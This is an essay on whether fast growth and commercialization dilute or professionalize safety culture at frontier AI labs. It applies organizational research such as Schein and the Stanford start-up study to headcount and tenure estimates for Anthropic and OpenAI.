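# How rapid hiring and commercialization change safety culture at AI labs

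## What safety norms are and what growth could do to them

A company's safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how its staff behave when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or convenience. Investigators introduced the phrase after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, and other hazardous industries later adopted it. It now comes up often in arguments about frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. These labs began as small research groups, and some of their founders talked early on about the harm that very capable AI might do. They have since become large organizations that sell products and have customers and investors to satisfy.

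Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Stock awards were a key recruiting tool during that growth, but people join such a company for many reasons. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay from mid-2025, an engineer who had spent a little over a year at OpenAI and helped to launch its coding product, Codex, listed what he had wanted from the job: an intuition for how the models were trained and where they were heading, very good colleagues, and a great product to launch. None of this conflicts with safety, and he thought that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. But his reasons differ from the worry about AI that leads some people to found a lab, which raises the question of what happens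 to the founders' worry when several thousand colleagues like him arrive.

Nolan's (2026) news article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* describes "true believers", "IPO hopefuls" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public) and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and effort). It also reports an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

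### Three levels of culture

Judging whether growth has changed a culture requires a definition of culture, and the usual starting point is the work of Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at MIT. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984), Schein defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to survive in its environment and to hold together. The assumptions must have worked well enough that the group teaches them to new members as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Teaching is part of the definition because a group that has never had to choose what to pass on has not yet found out whether its members agree. By that standard, a lab of fifty friends has a largely untested culture until its first big wave of hiring.

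Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them. The most visible level is artifacts, which include offices, documents, organization charts, rituals, published lists of values, and visible behaviour. The second level is the beliefs and values that members state when asked why they do what they do. The deepest level is basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely mention them.

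One decision can show all three. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester reports that the model gives useful help with a dangerous biological procedure if the user rewords the request a few times. The lab delays the release by two weeks.

The artifacts are the tester's report, the new date in the calendar, the messages in which managers argued about it, and the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. An outsider could collect all of these and still not know why the date moved. Perhaps the lab listens to its testers, or perhaps the servers were not ready either and the objection gave managers a more respectable reason for the delay. Schein illustrates the problem with pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both temples and tombs.

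An interviewer who asks the head of product will hear the stated value, something like "we don't ship until we are confident that it's safe". That may be why the date moved, but Schein cautions that stated values can also be aspirations or after-the-fact rationalizations.

A lab's basic assumptions are the things nobody at a meeting thinks to argue about. In one lab, everyone assumes that a single tester can hold up a release, so the discussion goes straight to how to fix the model. In another, everyone assumes that the date can move only for a proven disaster, so the tester has until Thursday to produce the proof. Both labs might end up with the same two-week delay, but they would act differently in a harder case, such as when the objection is vaguer or a rival has just released something better. Schein observes that a group treats anyone who questions a basic assumption as a foreigner or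 as slightly crazy. A practical way to tell the labs apart is to find out whether "why does one tester get to stop this?" or "why are we releasing this at all?" would get that reaction.

Schein also described how a value sinks to the bottom level, using the example of a manager who proposes more advertising when sales fall. At first her colleagues hear only her opinion. If they act on it and sales recover, the opinion becomes a shared belief, and after enough repetition nobody remembers that it was ever in doubt. Safety fits this process less well. A founder who delays a release also starts with only an opinion, but results don't confirm it in the same way. If the delay prevented harm, nobody sees the harm that was avoided, while the lost customers show up in that month's figures. Schein recognized that results cannot test some values, including moral ones. Groups maintain these through what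 he called social validation, in which members confirm one another's belief until it feels obvious. A norm of caution therefore seems to depend more than a sales technique does on who belongs to the group.

In the 1984 article, Schein argued that habits people learn to avoid anxiety last longer than habits they learn to solve a problem, because people who keep avoiding what they fear never find out whether the danger has passed. A founding team that learned caution out of real fear may therefore stay cautious for a long time, regardless of sales. Newcomers who never had that fear would have to learn the habit from people who did.

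### Stated values, enacted norms and rules

Enacted norms are what an organization's members actually expect of one another, as distinct from stated values, which the organization professes. Members learn these norms by watching who gets promoted and whose objections are ignored. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, on whom Schein drew, called the assumptions that guide behaviour "theories-in-use". Schein's example of a gap between stated values and enacted norms is Hewlett-Packard. The company's famous "HP Way" promised teamwork and management by consensus, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

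OpenAI is a less clear-cut case. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, published in December 2025, Fidji Simo, who runs the company's product side, wrote that at other companies a separate team checks safety last, as a gatekeeper, whereas at OpenAI "safety is everyone's job". The engineer's account in *Reflections on OpenAI* partly supports her. He saw many people working on safety, more than he thought readers of the company's critics would expect. But he saw more attention go to what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power or improve themselves at a runaway pace. He also described a strong bias toward action, with small groups starting projects without asking permission.

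So a lab can keep using the word "safety" as it grows while changing what it means by it. This is not necessarily a decline. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to deal with self-harm and abuse every day, and it would be negligent to ignore them in favor of a more distant danger. The evidence is also thin, because Simo had been in her post for four months, and the engineer, who worked on a product, called his own view a "little window". But judging whether a safety culture has weakened requires knowing which dangers it originally covered.

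A safety norm also differs from a safety rule. A rule is a written instruction that someone has the power to enforce, such as "no release without the testing team's signature". A norm is a shared expectation about how staff act when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or convenience, and it covers situations the rules don't. A rule can require a tester to file a report by Tuesday, but it can't do much to make her mention an odd result she saw only once, or to make the product manager read beyond the summary. However, a rule also binds people who don't share the norm, so a new sales director who thinks the concern is overblown still needs the signature. Either can exist without the other. For example, if the testing team has signed every release for three years and nobody can imagine it refusing, the norm has probably gone even though staff still follow the rule.

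(Schein himself put norms and rules together on the middle level, as things that members can state. A norm that people follow without ever stating it sits closer to his assumptions.)

### What the founders set out to do

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The slogan didn't mention risk, but Legg in particular was worried, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

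OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit lab. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the other founders said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return for investors. Its 2018 Charter restated the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI also put safety above winning by promising in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Simo acknowledged that no one planned a consumer or enterprise business at the start. Ten years later, 800 million people were using OpenAI's products every week.

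Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in January 2021. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) attributed their departure to disillusionment with OpenAI's approach to safety, while The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* more broadly cited disagreements over how to build AI. Both accounts fit Daniela Amodei's statement, reported in Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026), that the founders wanted an organization that put safety and responsibility first. Dario Amodei also said he hoped Anthropic's existence would push other labs to become more like it.

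Anthropic's purpose is also part of its legal structure. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), alongside a warning that Anthropic may not achieve it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers have good reason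 to keep a prospectus dull, so the tone alone is weak evidence about what happens in Anthropic's meetings. But this is the version of the purpose that thousands of new shareholders, many of them employees, will have read.

### Two claims about growth

Under Schein's theory, rapid growth could weaken a lab's culture but doesn't have to. His 1984 article ties the strength of a culture to how stable and alike the group's members are, and to how long and intense their shared experience has been. Very young companies and companies that keep changing their key executives therefore have weak cultures, more or less by definition. But he also thought a strong culture could survive heavy turnover in the lower ranks if the leaders stayed and trained newcomers hard, as elite military units do.

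The labs differ on that last condition. All seven of Anthropic's founders still work there. Anthropic has arranged for a company they control to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, nearly everyone in OpenAI's leadership in 2025 was doing a drastically different job from two or three years earlier, and the company was bringing in many senior people from outside. Schein thought outsiders who enter at a high level are especially likely to change a culture, though he considered how they do so an open question.

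He was also wary of treating a strong culture as a virtue, and cared more about what the culture contained and whether that fit the problems at hand. He suspected that older organizations may do better with a weak overall culture and a variety of subcultures, meaning norms shared within one team or profession but not across the company.

Two rival claims about the labs start from roughly this point.

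The dilution claim is that founding safety norms weaken as people who do not hold them become a larger share of the staff. Newcomers bring habits from previous employers, the veterans who could correct them are too few or have left, and pressure to release products meets less and less resistance.

According to the professionalization claim, growth replaces informal norms with specialist roles, written procedures, records and audits. A lab of fifty people depends on its founders' judgment in the moment, whereas a lab of five thousand can employ full-time model testers and set up a formal process for them to raise objections with decision-makers.

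Evidence on these claims comes from several kinds of sources, each showing a different level of the culture. Securities filings are the most dependable on structure, finances and headcount, because companies are legally liable for misstating them, but they show little about how meetings go. Executives' statements are a good record only of stated values. Memoirs by former staff get closest to enacted norms, but each covers one person's part of the company, and people with a story to tell are the most likely to write one. Reporters can reach employees who would never sign an essay, but their coverage may favor conflict over consensus because conflict makes a better article. Studies of other firms can have large samples and careful measurement, but they leave open how closely an AI lab resembles, say, an airline.

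A more direct test would ask one lab's staff the same questions before and after a period of rapid hiring, and compare the answers by job function and time at the lab. Time at the lab looks promising because the former engineer thought that the longer people had been at OpenAI, the more they saw it as a research lab or a "non-profit for good". Schein would not have trusted a questionnaire by itself. He wanted interviews with the people who train newcomers, a history of how the organization handled its crises, and long conversations between a puzzled outsider and an insider willing to explain. Such conversations would be hard to arrange at a company where, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, an employee could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

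## What happens to founding cultures as technology firms grow

The most useful evidence comes from a group of Silicon Valley start-ups that researchers followed as they grew in the 1990s. The researchers recorded which founding habits lasted, what disrupted them, and who left afterwards, but they did not measure safety.

### Why informal coordination stops working

In a company of fifty, a tester who finds something odd can walk over to whoever decides on releases. People know one another and hear most of what matters, so the company needs few rules. The usual explanation for why this stops working is that the number of links between people grows faster than the number of people. If each of n people keeps in touch with every other, the company has n(n−1)/2 links.

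| People | Possible links | Time each person needs to talk to every colleague for five minutes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | about 4 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 42 hours |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | about 417 hours |

When a firm's staff grows tenfold, the number of possible pairs of colleagues grows about a hundredfold. If, for illustration, each employee talked with every colleague for five minutes a month, the talks would take each person a full working week every month at a firm of 500 people. At 5,000 people, they would take more hours than anyone works.

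A large company can't run on everybody talking to everybody, but its culture need not weaken as a result, because people don't need a direct link to every colleague. If 5,000 people work in 625 teams of eight, there are only 17,500 links within the teams, and a simple reporting tree connects the whole company with 4,999 lines, one for each person except the chief executive.

Adding layers of management can also keep staff concerns from reaching the chief executive. If every manager has eight direct reports, most junior staff have one manager between them and the chief executive in a company of fifty, and three in a company of 5,000. If each manager passes on four out of five concerns, about 80% reach the chief executive in the small company and about 51% in the large one, even though the managers are equally conscientious.

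How much hierarchy a company adds also depends on who works there. *The Growth of Hierarchy in Organizations*, a study of new ventures, found that firms whose range of knowledge widened were less likely to add hierarchy if their employees did similar tasks or had shared experience at previous employers. Anthropic started with the advantage of shared experience because its founders came from OpenAI together, but it presumably lost some of that advantage as it hired from elsewhere.

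### Greiner's stages

The best-known account of how companies change with size is a 1972 article by Larry Greiner, a management scholar, which *Harvard Business Review* reprinted in 1998. Greiner divided a company's life into five calm periods and argued that the management methods used in each one cause the crisis that ends it. The founders first manage by working long hours and talking constantly with staff, until the company grows too large for this and lacks leadership. A professional manager then imposes direction, until specialists who know more than their bosses tire of waiting for orders. Top managers delegate, but lose track of what the divisions are doing. They introduce planning and review to regain control, but these create too much paperwork. Finally, the company replaces some of the paperwork with teamwork. Greiner wasn't sure what crisis would end that period, but he suspected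 exhaustion.

Larry Greiner estimated that each stage of a company's growth has four to eight calm years before a crisis. Anthropic grew from dozens of employees to thousands in less than four years, so if the stages are real, it has had to deal with several of these crises at about the same time.

Growing companies may not go through Greiner's crises in sequence. Greiner worked from case histories and did not follow a large sample of companies from their founding. His crises are also broad enough that a historian could find one of them in almost any company's past. His scheme is a good list of the problems that come with size, but a poor guide to when they occur.

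### The Stanford project

James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford started the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies in 1994 and worked on it with Diane Burton of MIT and others. They chose young Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology, each with at least ten employees. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) reported in *Labor Pains* that 173 of the 376 firms they contacted took part. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the team deliberately over-sampled larger and younger firms. Even so, the firms were small by the standards of today's labs, with a median of about 40 employees and a maximum of about 1,660 in the staff turnover data.

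The researchers asked a founder of each company whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They then sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep people at the company, what the company hired for, and how it controlled the work. That allowed 36 combinations, but many answers fell into five.

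| Model | What keeps staff | What the company hires for | What controls the work | Founders who had it | Firms that still had it at the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Specific skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
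| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Specific skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Specific skills | The boss's direct oversight | 5 | 3 |

These counts come from a 2006 paper by Hannan, Baron and colleagues, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*. They had both interviews for 156 firms. The other 70 founders described mixtures that fit none of the five models.

Baron and colleagues thought the star model came from academic science. Among medical technology and research firms, 42% of founders had this model, compared with less than 2% elsewhere. DeepMind and the early OpenAI, which recruited heavily among academic researchers, seem closest to it, while Anthropic, whose founders shared a worry, looks more like a commitment firm. These are guesses based on public accounts, and a lab could easily combine models.

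About half of the firms with a clear founding model still had it at the time of the interviews, when the typical firm was six years old. The number of bureaucracies had risen from 8 to 26, and 12 of the firms that became bureaucracies had started with the engineering model. None of the 11 commitment firms had become a bureaucracy. This is hard to reconcile with Greiner's sequence, in which every growing company must pass through formal direction.

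Among companies that still had a founder as chief executive, 64% had kept all three parts of the original model, compared with 24% of companies with a later chief executive.

### What changing the model did

Firms that changed more parts of their model lost more staff. Average turnover in the sample was 13% a year. In the simplest version of the analysis, predicted turnover was about 7% for a firm that changed nothing and about 21% for a firm that changed all three parts. (Baron and colleagues reported this gap as 3.92 percentage points because they analysed the square root of turnover and squared only the increase. Squaring both predictions before subtracting gives about 14 points.) The effect remained after controlling for industry, age, size, venture capital and public listing. Headcount by itself had no clear effect.

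If 13% of employees leave each year, 57% of the original group remain after four years. If 26% leave each year, fewer than 30% remain.

The people who left seem to have been mostly veterans. For each part of the model that changed, the share of staff with six months or less at the company was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. Baron and colleagues had no records of individual departures, so they inferred who had left from the remaining staff's tenure, and they called the result exploratory. But it fits their explanation that veterans had joined under one understanding of the job and felt that the company had broken it.

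Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001. Of the 154 they could analyse for survival, 28 failed, and changing the model roughly tripled the rate of failure. Hiring an outsider as chief executive had no noticeable effect unless the model changed as well. Changing the model had no significant effect on whether a firm went public, but among the 42 firms that did so during the study, those that had changed their model grew about 5% less in market value each month. Over three years, that would leave them worth less than a fifth of an otherwise identical firm, though this figure compounds a small monthly estimate from few companies and is less reliable than the finding on survival.

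The commitment model, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* describes as common among large companies in stable industries, did surprisingly well. Firms that began with it went public at about three times the rate of firms that began with the engineering model, and none failed. But there were only 11 of them, and if each had faced the sample's average risk of failure, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance that all survived.

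In the 2006 paper, neither the bureaucratic nor the autocratic model differed significantly from the engineering model on failure, and the estimate for bureaucracies leaned toward fewer failures. The paper therefore doesn't establish Hannan's view, reported in a Stanford article (Rigoglioso 2007), that bureaucratic and autocratic firms fail most often. His other remark in the article, that bureaucratic models suit larger companies but that switching to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous, fits the data better.

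Trouble at a company might cause both a change of model and a later failure. Hannan and colleagues could rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because the changes they measured came before the failures. They also found few differences beforehand between firms that changed and firms that didn't, and in the earlier study, the effect on turnover remained after controlling for layoffs, financial turmoil and executive departures. A hidden cause remains possible, and the founders were recalling their original intentions years later.

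### Imprinting

Researchers call the lasting effect of founders' early choices "imprinting." The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organizations keep features from the period of their founding. The best evidence for it in the Stanford project is that the founder's original model predicted how many managers and administrators a company had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not.

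This happens partly because early choices reinforce one another. A founder who hires for cultural fit gets employees who can supervise one another informally. They then hire more people like themselves, and the company never builds the procedures that strangers would need. Removing any one of these practices strains the others. The makeup of the early workforce also has lasting effects, alongside the founder's model. AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, a summary of an earlier paper from the project, reports that firms with more women at the start had proportionately fewer managers later.

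A founding culture's influence can fade, though. Baron and colleagues expected fewer employees to leave firms whose first chief executive had stayed longer. They found only a weak effect, which disappeared once they accounted for changes to the firm's employment model.

Formality can also be part of a company's founding culture. One founder in the study, who had worked at large technology companies, wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and set up controls suited to a far larger firm. Her company had low turnover. Companies that started as bureaucracies and stayed that way kept their staff about as well as any other kind. Engineers disliked it when a company became bureaucratic, but they seem to have tolerated bureaucracy if the company was open about it when they joined.

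Few founders planned far ahead for managing their staff. Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* reports that nearly half of the companies it covers left employees to shape the culture and do the traditional work of a personnel department, while only 6.6% had the formal personnel management of a typical company. Many tech start-ups also neglect channels for reporting misbehavior, and those channels matter more for safety than most of what a personnel department does.

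### Google

The Stanford firms were mostly small, and the project followed them for only a few years. Google is a single case, but it has a long record, and its founders wrote down what they wanted. In a 2004 letter to prospective shareholders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. They repeated the motto "Don't be evil", promised to do good things for the world even if it meant giving up some short-term gains, and encouraged staff to spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. Employees could question the founders at a weekly company meeting. Google prized talented people and gave them freedom, which puts it near the star model. It had hired an outsider, Eric Schmidt, as chief executive in 2001, but the founders and much of their model remained.

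Google grew from about 3,000 employees at the end of 2004 to about 85,000 in the spring of 2018. That spring, around 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The letter cited the company's motto, "Don't be evil". Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Most of the signatories must have joined long after 2004, so the founding norm had reached people the founders never trained. That counts against the simplest form of the claim that growth dilutes a founding culture. But only about one employee in twenty signed, and the rest may have disagreed, or agreed and kept quiet.

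Employees had less room for this kind of objection afterwards. In 2019 Pichai replaced the weekly meeting with a monthly one about products and strategy. He said the old format no longer worked, partly because of the company's size and partly because employees leaked what they heard. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after protesters had won it.

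Google's public protests are better evidence of its norms than its letters to shareholders, because the protests show employees acting on a norm even when doing so went against their own interests. *Engineering Culture*, a critical ethnography of another large technology company that management writers had praised for its culture, similarly treats with caution the official claim that culture drove the staff to peak performance.

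### Do the findings apply to safety norms?

The Stanford researchers asked founders how they meant to attract, select and control staff, but not what an employee should do when a product seemed dangerous and a customer was waiting. The outcomes they tracked were commercial, apart from turnover. A lab could halve its testing time and still do well on those commercial measures by surviving, going public and gaining value.

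An engineer can tell at once when her company puts a manager over her or starts hiring for narrower skills, and she may quit over it. She is less likely to notice that testers on another floor now raise fewer objections. A safety norm could therefore fade without the wave of resignations that followed changes to employment models, so low turnover among veterans wouldn't prove that the norm was intact.

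The findings still matter for safety because a company's employment model affects who joins, who stays and whose opinion counts. A lab that shifts from relying on peers to correct careless work to relying on managers and procedures as it grows has changed how it maintains its safety norms, even if nobody intended to. The longtime employees who leave over such a change may also be the people most likely to remember why the lab was cautious.

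The effect of what leaders say about safety may also depend on the company's other practices. Burton and O'Reilly (2004), in *Walking the talk*, found that high-technology start-ups were more likely to go public and less likely to fail if they had personnel practices designed to build commitment, and also if their leaders professed matching values. Each tended to increase the benefit of the other. Applying this to safety is only an analogy, but it suggests that a chief executive's speeches about caution will have less effect at a company that promotes people mainly for shipping quickly.

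The results are a particular problem for the professionalization claim, which depends on a move toward bureaucracy. In the Stanford data that move raised turnover, most of all in the one star firm that made it. Engineering firms made the same move with less disruption. If the labs did begin closer to the star or commitment model, the procedures they add to protect safety could drive out some of the people who already cared about it. A lab would probably lose fewer of them if it explained early on that such procedures were coming, as the founder with the handbook in effect did.

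## How fast the labs have grown and how new their staff are

Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% to 5,300 in the year to 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. In an average week, it added more people than the typical firm in the Stanford project employed, which was about 40. When a lab grows that fast, headcounts alone are enough to estimate how few of its staff can have been there in its early years.

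### Counting the staff

Good headcounts are scarce because the labs have had little obligation to publish them. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) were private, while DeepMind and Meta's AI lab were parts of larger companies. Anthropic's prospectus has changed this for one lab. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), so public figures for its staff still come mostly from reporters and former employees.

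Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, collects AI companies' staff counts and rates their reliability. Its *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) rates a number from an official source as "confident", one from a credible news report as "likely", and anything weaker as "uncertain". Epoch's oldest staff count for OpenAI comes from a tax return, on which the non-profit listed 52 people employed at some point in 2016.

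The most recent figure for OpenAI is much less certain. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about it.

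The table's headcounts for Google DeepMind and xAI come from DirectIndustry's (2025) ranking of AI companies. That ranking also put Anthropic's revenue at $87 million when the company was earning billions, so the ranking's headcounts deserve little trust. Anthropic's headcount of about 950 comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted by Contrary Research.

| Lab | Date | Headcount | Source | Standing |
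|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | You and colleagues | Tax filing |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Pasricha | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Pasricha | Press report |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | A little over 1,000 | *Reflections on OpenAI* | Former employee |
| OpenAI | Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | *Reflections on OpenAI* | Former employee |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Tetley | Press report, unnamed sources |
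| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 (target) | Tetley | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha | Press report |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha | Press report |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | About 950 | Contrary Research | Company statement |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | IBTimes UK | Filing |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | Worked out from the 170% growth in IBTimes UK | Derived from filing |
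| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | IBTimes UK | Filing |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 6,000 | DirectIndustry | Estimate |
| xAI | 2025 | 900 | DirectIndustry | Estimate |

Meta is not in the table because it doesn't have to report its AI lab's staff separately and there is no reliable outside count. The xAI figure is out of date because Musk's SpaceX now runs the company's chatbot, Grok. DeepMind's figure of 6,000 is consistent with Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, which showed OpenAI and Anthropic with much smaller staffs than DeepMind in September 2025. But part of DeepMind's size came from a merger with Google Brain, another Google AI group, whose staff already worked for Google.

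OpenAI's headcount grew by about 38% a year between 2016 and February 2023, then more than doubled every year for the next three years. Anthropic's has roughly tripled every year since the start of 2023. Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality, because "talent density beats talent mass". Its growth rate did ease a little, from about 3.1 times in 2024 to 2.7 times in the year to September 2026, but it added about 3,300 people in that later year, compared with about 640 in 2024.

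### Why online profiles give different numbers

A company's filing gives the number of people it employed on a particular date. Many commercial databases instead count the people who name the company as their employer on a professional networking site. That count includes some contractors, fellows and interns, as well as some former employees who don't update their profiles for months, and it misses employees who have no profile.

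These errors are small or partly cancel out in a stable company, but delays in updating profiles matter much more in a fast-growing lab. If Anthropic's new hires had all taken three months to update theirs, a count on 30 September 2026 would have missed everyone who joined after June and come to about 4,100, more than a fifth below the true figure.

Delay could explain why Contrary Research listed 1,097 Anthropic employees "as of 2025". At the growth rate implied by the filing, Anthropic passed that number around February 2025 and had nearly twice as many employees by September. Contrary Research also described 1,097 as a 471% increase since 2022, which implies about 190 employees in 2022, but Pasricha's reporting gives 85 at the start of 2023. Counts for past years built from profiles can be too high if, for example, employees list the start date of an earlier fellowship or contract with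 the company.

Counts also differ in whom they include. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff and leaves out part-time contractors who produce training data. For Google, it counts the main AI division, DeepMind. Many of OpenAI's employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind, so the two headcounts are not directly comparable even when both are accurate. Headcounts can also be out of date, because a reporter may publish a number that is already months old.

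### From headcount to tenure

Suppose a lab had 1,000 employees a year ago and has 3,000 now. If 10% of the original 1,000 have left, 900 remain, and they make up 30% of the current staff. In general, the share of today's staff who were there a year ago is

(1 − a) / g

where a is attrition, the fraction of last year's staff who have since left, and g is the growth factor, today's headcount divided by last year's. Over a longer period of T years, with the same attrition each year, the share is (1 − a)^T / G, where G is the growth over the whole period. People who joined and left within the period don't affect the result, since they appear in neither headcount.

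The only public check on this comes from *Reflections on OpenAI*, by the engineer Calvin French-Owen. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and over 3,000 a year later, and by then he was in the top 30% by tenure. The formula gives the same 30% for a company that triples in size while 10% of its original staff leave. This doesn't show that OpenAI's attrition was 10%, because if the company had 1,100 people when he joined rather than 1,000, the same 30% would mean that 18% of them had left.

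The share of new staff depends mostly on growth, so the uncertainty about attrition matters less. If a lab triples in a year and nobody leaves, a third of its staff have been there for at least a year. If a fifth of the original staff leave and the lab still triples, that share falls to 27%. A lab that wanted a more experienced workforce would therefore gain more from hiring more slowly than from persuading everyone to stay.

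The best available attrition figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. As quoted in *#2 AI Labs*, it found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at the same rate in both years, annual attrition is about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. Figures like these usually come from public career profiles, so they probably miss some recent departures.

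| Lab and period | Growth factor | Share of staff at the end who were there at the start, if nobody left | With attrition at SignalFire's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 to mid-2025 | 3 | 33% | 27% |
| OpenAI, February 2023 to March 2026 | 12 | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI, March to December 2026, if it met its target | 1.8 | 56% | 48% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.7 | 37% | 33% |
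| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 5.6 | 18% | 15% |
| Anthropic, start of 2023 to September 2026 | 62 | 1.6% | 1% |

About two-thirds of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had been there for less than a year. If a company keeps growing and losing people at Anthropic's recent rates, half of its staff will have joined within the past seven or eight months. If a company doesn't grow and loses 13% of its staff a year (the average in the Stanford sample), half of its staff will have joined within about the past five years.

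Schein tied the strength of a culture to the experiences its members have shared, and few people now at the labs were there for the early ones. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, when it had at most about 300 employees. They can make up at most 6% of the staff of September 2026. Everyone else joined after the framework existed and did not see the arguments that produced it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. The company had about 770 employees around that time, so at most 17% of the staff of March 2026 were there for the crisis, and with normal attrition the share is probably nearer 11%.

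These shares count every employee equally, but early employees, including Anthropic's founders, often hold senior posts, so the 1% have influence far out of proportion to their number. The formula also assumes that long-serving staff leave at the same rate as everyone else. In the Stanford firms, long-serving staff were more likely to leave when a company changed its employment model. If that has happened at the labs, the true shares are lower than those in the table.

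An average also hides big differences within a company. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it planned to triple its international workforce that year and open its first Asian office, in Tokyo. Unless colleagues transfer from elsewhere, everyone in a new office is new to the company, and the people who could explain how it usually handles a safety objection are several time zones away.

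### Revenue has grown faster than staff

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint. Its revenue per employee over the twelve months to September 2026 was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* sets this beside $3.2 million at Meta and $2.5 million at Google. (Anthropic appears to divide by its headcount at the end of the period. Dividing by average headcount, which is fairer to a company that grew so much during the year, would give something closer to $9.6 million.)

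The pattern at OpenAI is similar, though the figures are rougher. In 2022, the year before it began charging for ChatGPT, its revenue was $28 million, or about $75,000 for each of the 375 people it employed the following February. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) as $13 billion in August 2025, or at most about $4.3 million per employee. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was bringing in $2 billion in revenue a month, which is about $5.3 million a year for each of its 4,500 employees.

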